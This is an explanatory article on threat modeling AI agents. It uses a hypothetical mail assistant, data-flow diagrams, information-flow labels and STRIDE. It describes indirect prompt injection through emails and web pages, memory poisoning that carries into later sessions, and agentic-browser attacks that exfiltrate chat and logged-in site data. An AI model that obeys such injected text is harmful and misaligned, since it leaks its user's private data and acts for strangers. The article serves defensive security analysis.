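# Threat modeling and comparative security auditing of AI agent architectures

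## What an agent architecture is and what a security assessment asks of it

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. This software, the harness (some writers call it a scaffold or an agent framework), builds the text that the model reads, runs the actions that the model requests, and handles memory and permissions. An agent architecture is the arrangement of models, harness, tools, memory, permissions, and any communication between agents. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are not part of the architecture. Two products can therefore run the same model but differ greatly in what an attacker can do with them.

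A security assessment of such a system tries to establish what an attacker could make it do, and how good the evidence for the answer is. Most of the methods predate language models. They were developed for software in which, unlike in an agent, programmers decide in advance which operation can follow which.

A hypothetical mail assistant takes requests from its user, reads the inbox, fetches web pages, reads and writes a memory file, and sends email. The user might typically ask it to find the plumber's latest message, look up the firm's opening hours on its website, and reply to arrange a visit.

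### The agent loop

The core of an agent is a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the mail assistant would work the same way:

1. The harness assembles the context window, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. It holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's new request.
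2. The model produces text. This is either a final answer for the user or a tool call, an output that the harness executes as an action, such as opening the plumber's message.
3. The harness executes the tool call.
4. The harness appends the result, here the full text of the message, to the context and queries the model again.

The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Codex adds new material to the end of the prompt without changing what came before, so an email added at the fourth step is still there on every later pass. But each model limits the combined number of input and output tokens (word fragments). As a conversation approaches that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which may or may not include a hostile sentence from the original.

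Each item in the Codex prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The role is a label in the text, and nothing in the basic loop traces a tool call back to the item that prompted it. Codex also has harder limits, including a sandbox that restricts file and network access, but Bolin notes that the sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user connects through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, have to provide their own guardrails. Recording that an agent "runs in a sandbox" therefore doesn't establish which actions the sandbox restricts.

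### Control flow that runs through the model

In a conventional mail program, a programmer writes both the code that forwards a message and the code that decides when to forward it. A message's content can affect what the program does, as when a filter moves spam to another folder, but a reviewer can list the possible branches by reading the code. In the mail assistant, the harness fixes only which tools exist and what arguments they accept. The model's output determines which tool runs next and with what arguments.

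At step t, the model samples an output aₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the context cₜ. The harness executes aₜ, obtains a result rₜ, and appends aₜ and then rₜ to cₜ to form the next context, cₜ₊₁. Anyone who can write part of rₜ can therefore influence aₜ₊₁ and every action after it. This is called model-mediated control flow, because text that enters the system as data helps determine what the program does. Because the model samples its outputs, the same context can also lead to different actions on different runs, which makes testing harder.

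The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same point in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions (NIST, 2025). Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes an earlier example. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tones could command the switch. A new standard moved the signals to a separate channel in the 1980s. SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command, is another example of the same problem.

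Sources disagree about how closely prompt injection resembles SQL injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls the comparison dangerous. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so the database engine never interprets data as a command. A language model has no such separation to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training a model to favour some text, or marking other text as data, adds a distinction that the underlying mechanism does not enforce. NIST does liken the flaw to SQL injection, but it also concludes that current mitigations give no full protection, so the two agree on the cause and largely on the outlook. The comparison could still mislead a web developer, because an auditor can rule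 out SQL injection by confirming that every database query uses parameters, and there is no equivalent check for a model.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker is the agent's own user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the text arrives in data that the agent reads, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs and a candidate whose CV contains a hidden line telling the model to approve it.

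Indirect prompt injection matters more for the mail assistant, because its user has little reason to attack their own mailbox, whereas anyone who knows the address can put text into the context window. (With a support agent that a company opens to the public, the user may well be the attacker.) According to NIST, a model built into a mail client may forward private messages to the attacker, or send the hostile email to the whole contact list, so that it spreads like a worm. An attacker can also inject an instruction that forbids the model to use some tool, which disables part of the service.

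David C's definition places the fault in the application, where developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt and then treat the response as if a solid boundary had separated the two. This framing is useful to an assessor because the code shows what the harness does with the model's response, whereas only testing can show whether a given sentence will influence a given model.

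### Assets, attackers and boundaries

General security terms apply to agents with little change. The draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) from W3C, the web standards consortium, defines several. An asset is something valuable. A threat is a potential event or action that could do damage, and the attacker, or threat actor, is the entity it comes from. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit, and an attack exploits a vulnerability to carry out the threat.

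In the mail assistant, the assets include the contents of the inbox, the memory file and the ability to send mail in the user's name. One threat is that private mail leaves the account. The matching vulnerability is the combination of a model that may act on instructions in an email and a harness that will send a message to any address the model supplies. A threat model describes what needs protection, from whom, what that attacker can reach and what can go wrong.

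A security assessment needs more than a name for the attacker. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes an attacker by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. For example, a stranger who sends one email to get private data is outside the system, sees at most what the assistant sends back, and tries once. A defence against that stranger may do nothing against someone who tampers with a software library inside the harness.

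A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or control passes between parts that are trustworthy to different degrees. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* treats it as a logical construct that may or may not match a physical division. *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, explains that Adam Shostack, who wrote a widely used textbook on threat modeling, now drops the word "trust" because some learners got stuck on its meaning. The post also observes that "boundary" informally covers a conceptual location, the policy that should hold there and the technical system that enforces it. In an agent, a boundary can have a location and a policy but no technical system to enforce the policy. For example, it is easy to draw a line between the inbox and the context window and to write a policy that the agent must treat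 email as information, never as orders, but often the only safeguard is a sentence in the prompt asking the model to comply.

In *SoK*, a systematization of research on the attack surface of agents, Dehghantanha (2026) singles out two boundaries. The first is where outside content enters the context, and the second is where the model's output becomes an action. At the second boundary, Dehghantanha treats the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything runs. Dehghantanha nevertheless places the weights and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. These positions are compatible because tampering with the weights would compromise the system, but intact weights do not make any particular output safe.

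Chu traces failures at the first boundary to how agents rank instructions. In a typical deployment, the developer's instructions should outrank the operator's, the operator's should outrank the user's, and text from the environment should come last. Most agents give environment text far more weight than that. Chu calls this failure "principal trust inversion" and identifies it as the cause of every tool-level attack in a survey of 116 papers. A single author classified those papers and no second reader checked the classifications, so "every" may be too strong. The diagnosis also leaves open which component should enforce the ranking. If David C is right, the model cannot do so reliably and the harness must do it instead.

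### The confused deputy

In security, a deputy is a program that uses its own authority on someone else's behalf. It is confused when a person with less authority gets it to use its authority for their purposes. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing information was lost.

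In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and no way to specify which one applied to a particular write, so no single line of code was at fault. Checking file names would not have helped much, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use its own capability for the statistics. A user with no right to the billing file could not pass a capability for it.

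The mail assistant is a deputy in the same position. It holds its user's authority to send mail. A stranger without that authority can send an email describing an action, and if the assistant carries it out, the mail server receives only valid credentials. The parallel is weaker for repairs. Different code in Tymshare's compiler wrote the statistics and the debugging output, and the compiler lacked only a way to express that difference. A model provides no reliable record of whose wishes a tool call serves. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to limit what it can do when confused.

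One rule, from an exchange between the software developer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an email assistant from sending anything in the user's name once it had opened a plumber's message, so it could not reply to arrange a visit. The rule would protect the mailbox but remove much of the assistant's utility, meaning the share of legitimate tasks it completes.

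### Threat modeling, auditing, benchmarking and red teaming

Writers on agent security often use these four terms for one another. The activities take different inputs and support different claims.

Threat modeling is reasoning about a design. Shostack describes it as a collection of techniques for proactive security analysis. It needs only a description of the system, so a team can begin before any code exists, and it produces a set of threats with a response to each. Its weakness is that the real system may differ from the description. W3C tells people writing web standards to concentrate on an ideal version in which everyone has implemented everything correctly. That assumption is reasonable for a standard, but it seldom holds for a product.

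An audit examines a particular version and configuration of a product. HITRUST's *Appendix C Glossary of Terms* gives NIST's definition of an audit as an independent review of records and activities to judge whether controls are adequate and operations follow policy. An auditor of the mail assistant would read the harness code, check what the assistant's mail account is allowed to do, and review traces, the full records of past runs. The findings apply to that version and may not hold after a new release. They also depend on who does the audit. Shostack distinguishes the people who create a system from outsiders, such as researchers or consumers comparing products, because the two groups differ in their access to information, skills and choices. An outsider may be able to examine only the product's behaviour.

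A benchmark is a fixed, scored set of tests. The benchmarks NIST lists include AgentDojo, which measures how vulnerable agents are to hostile instructions in the data their tools return. Scores are comparable because every agent takes the same tests, but they cover only the attacks in the set.

In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker to search for failures. NIST's glossary describes a *red team* as an authorized group that emulates a potential adversary to improve an organisation's security. Automated versions use one model to write attacks, a second as the target and a third as judge. One working attack proves that a weakness exists, but a search that finds none is much weaker evidence that the system is secure. As NIST warns, evaluations can miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find, and they describe the system at a single moment.

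Suppose the mail assistant's threat model includes leaks of private mail, so its designers require the user to confirm every new recipient. An auditor reading the code finds that it doesn't apply this rule to replies. A benchmark in which every hostile email requests a message to a new address gives the assistant a perfect score. A red team might find the gap in an hour or never. These results can all be correct, so readers learn little from a statement that someone "tested" an agent unless it also describes how.

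### Four questions that put the work in order

The most common framework for threat modeling consists of four questions. The first, in Shostack's *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024), is "What are we working on?" The others are what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team did a good job.

Many people replace the first question, "What are we working on?", with "What are we building?" Shostack objects that this pushes a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change. This objection is weaker for an outside assessor, who isn't building anything and may well want to examine the whole product. The answer to either question is usually a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's parts and what passes between them. W3C adds the question "Who is affected?" at this stage. For the mail assistant,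 the answer includes everyone who has ever written to the user, because their messages are in the inbox too and they weren't asked for consent.

To answer the second question, assessors list threats, often using STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types. Attack trees then show how an attacker could combine separate weaknesses to reach a goal. For the third question, W3C sorts responses into four strategies: eliminate the threat, reduce it, transfer it to another party or accept it. Removing the assistant's ability to send mail would eliminate one threat. Adding a confirmation step would reduce it, by an amount that depends on how carefully people read the requests. Agents make the third question harder because assessors must also determine which protections hold no matter what text the model produces.

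According to Shostack, the question "Did we do a good job?" began as a fairly mechanical check that a team had a diagram and had found some threats. For agents, answering it becomes the largest part of the work. A reviewer of ordinary software can get much of the answer from the code, but an agent's code relies on a model whose behaviour the reviewer can't determine by reading. The reviewer therefore also needs evidence of how the agent behaves, which comes from audits of real products, benchmark scores, attacks by people who revise them when a defence holds, and comparisons of architectures that run the same model. Another team can check that evidence only if the first team recorded which version it examined, what permissions the agent had, and what happened on each run.

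## Drawing the system: data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Later steps of an assessment start from the data-flow diagram (DFD) that answers "What are we working on?" The notation has four elements:

- An external entity is a person or system outside the one under analysis that exchanges data with it, such as the mail assistant's user.
- A process does something with data, as the assistant itself does.
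- A data store keeps data for later use, such as the inbox or the memory file.
- A data flow is an arrow along which data moves from one part to another.

For security work, analysts add trust boundaries to the data-flow diagram. *The analysis approach of ThreatGet* (2021), which describes a tool for automated threat analysis, notes that a trust boundary is not an actual part of the system. Two analysts can therefore agree on every component and still draw the boundary in different places.

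The team first draws the system, then marks the trust boundaries, then inspects every arrow that crosses one, asking who could have written the data and what the receiving part will do with it. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, reduces each inspection to a yes/no question. The auditor checks whether text entering the prompt or the memory is safe to place among trusted instructions, and whether an action reaching the file system stays inside its permitted folder and size limit.

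Inspecting only the data flows that cross a trust boundary saves work, but the results then depend on where the boundaries are drawn. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies this method to a healthcare system with eight boundaries and assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure. If a team made the same assumption and put the mail assistant's model and harness in one zone, nobody would inspect the step from model output to tool call, which Dehghantanha considers one of the two critical boundaries in an agent.

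The line can also mean three different things, according to *Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020): it can separate levels of privilege, mark the parts that an attacker supposedly cannot reach, or show which components run in the same place. The mail assistant's inbox is on the user's mail server, behind the user's password, so it falls on the trusted side if the line follows privilege or location. But any stranger can write to the inbox, so it falls outside if the line follows the attacker's reach. The attacker's reach matters most for prompt injection, and a team should write down that its line is based on that.

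### The missing control flow

A DFD does not show control flow. It can show that a process receives web pages and sends email, but not when it does either, under what conditions, or whether one leads to the other. In conventional software this omission was mostly harmless because reviewers could find the missing information in the code. A reviewer could check whether a web page could trigger an email by looking for a path from the fetching code to the sending code, and often there was none. The reviewer could also split a process into subprocesses until the diagram showed which input fed which output.

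The exceptions were programs that treated data as code. Sion and colleagues give SQL injection as an example and object that a DFD uses the same arrow for a database query as for any other data. In an agent, any text in the context window can act as an instruction. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which classifies research on permission systems for agents, therefore replaces the separate categories of data flow and control flow with a single one, "task flow", for the combined movement of information and instructions.

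Splitting the process into subprocesses doesn't help much either, because every input would still end up in what *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of data leaks from agents, describes as one flat context window.

### Eight arrows and sixteen paths

The simplest diagram of the mail assistant has one process, the assistant, with four arrows going in and four coming out.

| Arrow | What it carries | Who can write or receive it |
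|---|---|---|
| User to assistant | Requests | The user |
| Inbox to assistant | Messages | Anyone who knows the address can write them |
| Web to assistant | Pages | Whoever controls the page can write it |
| Memory to assistant | Notes from earlier sessions | The assistant wrote them, perhaps under someone else's influence |
| Assistant to user | Replies | The user |
| Assistant to sent mail | Messages in the user's name | Any address can receive them |
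| Assistant to web | Requests for pages | Whoever runs the site receives them |
| Assistant to memory | Notes | Later sessions read them |

All four inputs enter the context window, so any input can influence any of the four outputs, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 possible paths. In general, a process with m inputs and n outputs has m + n arrows but m × n paths. Adding a calendar that the assistant could read and write would increase the number of arrows from eight to ten and the number of paths from 16 to 25.

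Four of the 16 paths start with the user's request, and these are the ones the assistant is meant to serve. Strangers can write to two other sources, the inbox and the web, and three of the outputs can do serious harm. An email can disclose private data or commit the user to something, a web request can leak data in its URL, and a memory write can store a hostile instruction. These two sources and three outputs make six dangerous paths. The memory file adds three more once anything hostile gets into it. The last three paths run from the inbox, the web and the memory file to the assistant's reply, where the likely damage is a misleading answer.

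These paths are only possibilities, since the model may ignore a hostile instruction or the harness may block the action. An assessor can use the list to decide where to look for a control.

An attack can also combine two paths. Suppose a web page instructs the assistant to forward the bank's latest message to a stranger. The private data goes from the inbox to sent mail, as it does whenever the user asks the assistant to forward something, while the instruction goes from the web to sent mail. An analyst who follows only the private data sees an ordinary forwarded message. The forwarding is an attack because the instruction came from the web page instead of the user, and a DFD has no symbol for who requested an action.

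### Memory and later sessions

A memory write can carry a threat into later sessions. Suppose that on Monday the assistant reads a web page containing a false statement that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address, and saves this to its memory file. The context window is cleared when the session ends, but the file remains. On Thursday the user asks for help with an invoice, and the assistant reads the false statement back into its context from memory. An assessor who examined only Thursday's session would see the user's request and the assistant's own notes, but not the web page that the statement came from.

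*From Storage to Steering* (2026) calls this a memory control flow attack, because the stored text later changes which tools the agent chooses. Its threat model treats the tool implementations, the system prompt and the execution environment as trusted, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with them. Keeping system policies in a separate, protected part of memory doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker's text can enter the part that holds user information, and the agent can retrieve it from there when it plans.

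On the diagram, this attack follows the path from the web to memory, then the path from memory to sent mail, two of the 16 paths. A DFD doesn't show time, so for every store the assistant can write to, an assessor has to ask who could have influenced its contents in any earlier session.

### Labels that follow the data

One way to control these paths is to label each source by its trustworthiness. The context takes the lowest label of anything in it, and every resulting tool call takes the context's label. The harness then checks whether that label is high enough for the tool.

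Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the standard formal version. Data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and an operation called the join, written ⊔, combines labels. Joining T with T gives T, and joining anything with U gives U. In the notation of the agent loop, where the model reads context cₜ and produces output aₜ, and the harness obtains result rₜ, the rule is:

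ℓ(aₜ) = ℓ(cₜ)

ℓ(cₜ₊₁) = ℓ(cₜ) ⊔ ℓ(rₜ)

Here ℓ(x) is the label of x. Formal treatments rank labels by how restrictive they are, so they place U above T even though U means less trust. A join never turns U back into T, so once untrusted text enters the context, every later tool call in that session is untrusted too.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a mail agent. A user asks the agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outsider. Because the email is untrusted, the context is untrusted too, so the harness refuses to send mail to an external address even if it doesn't recognise the attack.

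Rewriting a text must not improve its label. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist across many requests, gives a summary of an untrusted email the same low label as the email, so an attacker can't make text trusted by having a model paraphrase it. Labels must also persist in memory. Monday's note has to keep its U on Thursday, because a harness that treats the whole memory file as trusted would again let untrusted text pass as trusted. *SPA* also applies the rule to branches and loops, where an action takes on the label of the data that determined whether it would run. This restores some of the control flow that a DFD omits.

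Analysts can reason similarly about a system that hasn't been built yet. In *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for Security Analysis*, Faily and Scandariato (2020) traced tainted flows, which carry data the system should not trust, by reading data-flow diagrams alongside usability and requirements models. They added nothing to the diagrams because richer notation would risk the simplicity that makes people willing to use them.

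### What the labels cost

When the mail assistant opens the plumber's message, its context becomes untrusted. If sending mail, fetching pages and writing to memory all require a trusted context, the assistant can no longer do any of them. Reading one web page has the same effect. Almost any useful task involves reading outside content like this, and almost everything the assistant tries to do afterwards is untrusted. Willison and Bista's rule about privileges leads to the same problem.

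Confidentiality labels recover part of the lost usefulness. In Kolluri and colleagues' version, each piece of data carries a list of people who may read it, and anything that combines two pieces may go only to people on both lists. An agent may then send data from an untrusted context if every recipient may read it. For example, the assistant may reply to the plumber after reading the plumber's message and a public web page, because the plumber and the user may both read the message and anyone may read the page. If the harness labels the reply by everything in the context, the assistant may not send it after also opening a message from the bank that only the user may read.

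The order of steps also matters. If the assistant opens the plumber's message before sending a web request, the request might disclose part of that message to the website's operator. If it looks up the opening hours first, it has no private mail to disclose. This order prevents this leak, but a malicious instruction in the plumber's message could still make the assistant send the plumber a foolish promise in the user's name.

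According to Kolluri and colleagues, strict enforcement of such policies has cut task completion by up to 30% on the AgentDojo benchmark. They argue that this comparison is unfair because it compares agents that work without any human approval with undefended agents that would keep stopping to ask for approval in a real product. They also let the user endorse a text, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten harmless tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But everything in the email then becomes trusted, including any hostile line the user failed to notice.

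A developer could also label parts of the context separately, so that one web page would not taint the whole context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes choosing these parts as an open problem, because a model processes its context as one stream of tokens that may mix several sources. The paper suggests that signed documentation from an authenticated source could justify a less restrictive label. A signature identifies the sender, but an attacker may have taken over the sender's account.

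Labels can also be a poor record of which source influenced an action. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested this on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. An existing label-based system had an F1 score of 0.522, while NeuroTaint, the paper's own tool, scored 0.928. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported flows that were real with the share of real flows that were reported. NeuroTaint's developers also built the benchmark. The tool works offline, so it is more useful for investigating an incident than for deciding whether a harness should send an email.

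### Trust zones in agentic browsers

An agentic browser has a built-in agent that can read pages and act in the user's accounts. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, January 2026) presents a threat model for these products, based on the security firm's attacks against several of them. It divides the system into four trust zones: the chat context, where the agent keeps its conversation and state; third-party servers, mainly those that run the model; browsing origins, which are the separate websites that hold the user's data; and the external network, which includes sites under an attacker's control. The eight arrows in the mail assistant's diagram leave out the third-party servers. If an outside company runs the model, every email the assistant reads also goes to that company.

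Trail of Bits sorts unwanted flows between the zones into four classes:

- INJECTION adds arbitrary data to the chat context through an untrusted route, such as a web page or an attached PDF.
- CTX_IN ("context in") brings sensitive data from a website into the chat context and, if someone else hosts the model, onward to that company.
- REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") uses data from the chat context to change something in the browsing origins, for example by logging the user in to a site or adding to the browsing history.
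- CTX_OUT ("context out") uses data from the chat context in a request to the outside, where an attacker may be able to observe it.

The worst attacks combine them. Trail of Bits used INJECTION alone to make an agent report that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Adding CTX_OUT let an attacker read the contents of the chat. Adding CTX_IN as well let the attacker read data from other sites where the user was logged in, because the agents reused the browser's login cookies. Combining INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. In the mail assistant, opening an email is both INJECTION and CTX_IN, because the same arrow in the diagram carries both strangers' text and private data. Sending mail supplies CTX_OUT, so these two tools are enough to steal private data.

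Trail of Bits names no products because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. The attacks are good evidence that the design flaw exists, but readers can't tell which browsers or versions had it.

Trail of Bits compares the attacks with two old problems in web security. In cross-site scripting, a website includes an attacker's data in a page, and a visitor's browser runs it as code. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is already logged in. Browsers limit such attacks with the same-origin policy, which restricts how a page from one site can access data from another. Trail of Bits proposes extending this policy to agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins of every page and file that had entered the chat. If the list were empty, the agent could make requests freely. If it contained one origin, the agent could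 make requests only to that origin. If it contained two or more, the agent could make no requests, because nobody could determine which origin had influenced the model's output.

This is also a label rule, but it uses a set of origins instead of T and U. It allows more than the two-label version while the agent stays on one site, but becomes just as strict when the agent reaches a second site. Trail of Bits recommends treating web search as a source with multiple origins, which the agent can use only while the set is empty.

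The rule also has a gap when strangers' text and private data share an origin. In one of Trail of Bits' attacks, a hostile direct message on Instagram led the agent to collect the user's contact names or snippets of other messages. The extended policy would stop the agent from sending these to an outside site but would still allow a request to Instagram, and Trail of Bits notes that the data could leave through Instagram's own chat. An inbox has the same weakness if the harness treats the whole mailbox as one origin.

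The firm's short-term fixes have drawbacks too. Running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins blocks several classes of violation, but it removes much of the reason to have such an agent. Showing users the exact text that goes to the model reveals hidden content, though people are unlikely to read long documents carefully.

### Whether the diagrams help analysts

Sion and colleagues argue that DFDs are not enough for systematic threat modeling. Their position paper uses a hospital system as an example and reports no experiment. They say the notation is simple, can show a system at different levels of detail, and doesn't depend on any particular technology. But they identify four kinds of information that it represents badly: security concepts such as trust boundaries, the data itself, reliance on lower layers such as an encrypted connection, and where each part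 runs. Analysts have to keep this information in separate notes or in their heads, which makes their results hard to reproduce. A richer modeling language would help, but Sion and colleagues concede that it would be harder to adopt.

In an experiment described in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to validate a list of real and fabricated threats. Students considered DFDs more useful when they also had sequence diagrams, which show messages between components in order. But when students had a sequence diagram, the DFD had no significant effect on their performance. Mbaka (2025), in the slides *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment*, reports the stronger finding that performance with and without the DFD was statistically equivalent.

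That result doesn't show whether a DFD is better than no diagram at all. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned follow-up to test whether some extra material is better than none, and whether more is better than some. Mbaka's slides report the results from four groups of participants. Some extra material was no better than none, adding more made no improvement, and DFDs were equivalent to help from a language model.

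*How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis* (Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, 2024) reports that DFDs clearly helped with a different task, answering security questions about an existing application. The researchers gave 24 master's students a web application's source code and a short description of it, then asked six questions, such as which connections used encryption. Each student worked once with a DFD and once without, on two similar applications a week apart. The average score was 4.79 out of 9 without a DFD and 6.75 with one, an increase of 41% (p = 0.0025). Scores improved most on a question about which services a component connected to, where the average doubled.

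The students took about the same time with the DFD (35 minutes) as without it (34 minutes). The DFD did not improve their scores for pointing to the code that supported their answers, which averaged 3.08 without it and 2.71 with it. Students who often used the links from the diagram to the code scored much higher on this, but they chose to use the links, so they may have been more careful to begin with.

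The two results are compatible. Schneider and colleagues measured how well students found facts about a system. Their diagrams, which a tool extracted from source code, showed many of those facts as annotations. Mbaka and colleagues measured how well students judged whether a threat was real. Neither experiment asked participants to come up with threats themselves, which is the main use of a DFD in the method described here.

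Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues studied that use on a system much like the mail assistant in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026). The system, a small company's software, reads customers' emails and attachments and generates market reports, partly with language-model agents. Its DFD has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers applied three threat modeling methods, all based on DFDs or an extended version, to the parts that use a language model. They compared the results with a list of ten common risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

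Two of the three methods identified prompt injection. None identified excessive agency, where a model has more power to act than it should, or improper output handling, where other software uses a model's output without checking it. This is a single case, and the researchers themselves matched the threats to the list. But the two risks that every method missed concern what a system does with a model's output, which is where all nine dangerous paths in the mail assistant end.

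## Listing threats: STRIDE and the frameworks built for agents

Once a team has drawn the system, it has to list what can go wrong, usually with the STRIDE checklist. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) recommended STRIDE to Microsoft's product teams for finding threats during design, before anyone looked for vulnerabilities in the code. The memo appeared in an internal journal and was not public for over a decade (Shostack, *20 Years of STRIDE*).

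Microsoft later combined the checklist with data-flow diagrams. In the resulting method, "STRIDE per element" (Shostack, *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*, 2008), an analyst goes through the diagram one element at a time and considers only the threat types that apply to that kind of element. Microsoft wanted a method that people without security expertise could use, and taught them with its one-page *stride chart* (2007).

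The table below pairs each threat type with the security property it violates, as listed in the encyclopedia article *STRIDE model*. The last column follows *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015).

| Threat type | What happens | Property violated | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another user or program | Authenticity | External entities, processes |
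| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action because nobody can prove it | Non-repudiability | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains data they should not see | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users lose access to the system | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
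| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | Authorization | Processes |

The simplest diagram of the mail assistant has one process, two data stores (the inbox and the memory file), three external entities (the user, websites and the people who receive mail) and eight data flows. The analyst therefore has 6 + 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 8 × 3 = 42 combinations of element and threat type to consider. For each one, the analyst goes through a tree of template threats, drops those that the team's stated assumptions rule out, and writes up the rest. If the team wrongly assumes that the mail server rejects forged senders, the analyst drops a real spoofing threat.

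### STRIDE on the mail assistant

This table applies the checklist to three of the assistant's elements. A dash means the threat type does not apply to that kind of element.

| Threat type | Assistant (process) | Memory file (data store) | Assistant to sent mail (data flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A program with stolen credentials passes as the assistant | – | – |
| Tampering | Someone alters the harness's code or settings | Someone changes a stored note | Someone alters a message in transit |
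| Repudiation | No log shows whether the user asked for an email | – | – |
| Information disclosure | A reply reveals private mail | Another program reads the notes | An eavesdropper reads outgoing mail |
| Denial of service | Huge messages use up the context window | Junk notes fill the file | A flood of messages gets the account blocked |
| Elevation of privilege | A stranger gets the assistant to use the user's right to send | – | – |

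Most of these threats also apply to a conventional mail program. The 1999 memo gives forged email as an example of spoofing, and a user falsely denying that they sent a message as an example of repudiation. Leaked mail is information disclosure whether a model or a programming error caused the leak. Missing logs are a repudiation threat in both cases, but an agent's log also has to show what prompted each message.

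STRIDE needs no changes for some agents. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that only passes requests between an employee and an internal database. The agent contacts no outside service and makes no decisions of its own, so replacing it with an ordinary program would hardly change the threats. The mail assistant differs because it reads strangers' text and then acts.

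That difference shows a limitation of analyzing one element at a time. The assistant's most serious threats are on the 16 paths from an input to an output, and none of the 42 combinations is one of those paths. The problem is older than agents, though an agent's shared context window makes it worse. Microsoft's 2006 article *Threat Modeling* acknowledges that nobody could yet prove that components individually immune to spoofing would stay immune when combined, and that threats often appear only when systems are joined.

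### Several labels for one attack

Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction to forward the latest message from the bank, and the assistant follows it. Analysts can reasonably classify this indirect prompt injection under three of STRIDE's six threat types.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* classifies untrusted text that enters the prompt as tampering, and *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) does the same for prompt injection. The attacker's words do change the text the model works from. But *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) classifies the attack as elevation of privilege. Kohnfelder and Garg's memo supports this choice, since its examples of elevation of privilege include untrusted data that runs as code in a trusted process and a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorized user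 (a confused deputy). Prompt injection could also count as spoofing, since the attacker's text passes as an instruction from the user.

Some writers don't limit each threat to a single category. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems that use language models, allows one or more STRIDE categories per threat. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a thesis that groups threats by security aspect, notes that prompt injection can leak data, violate integrity and produce malicious content.

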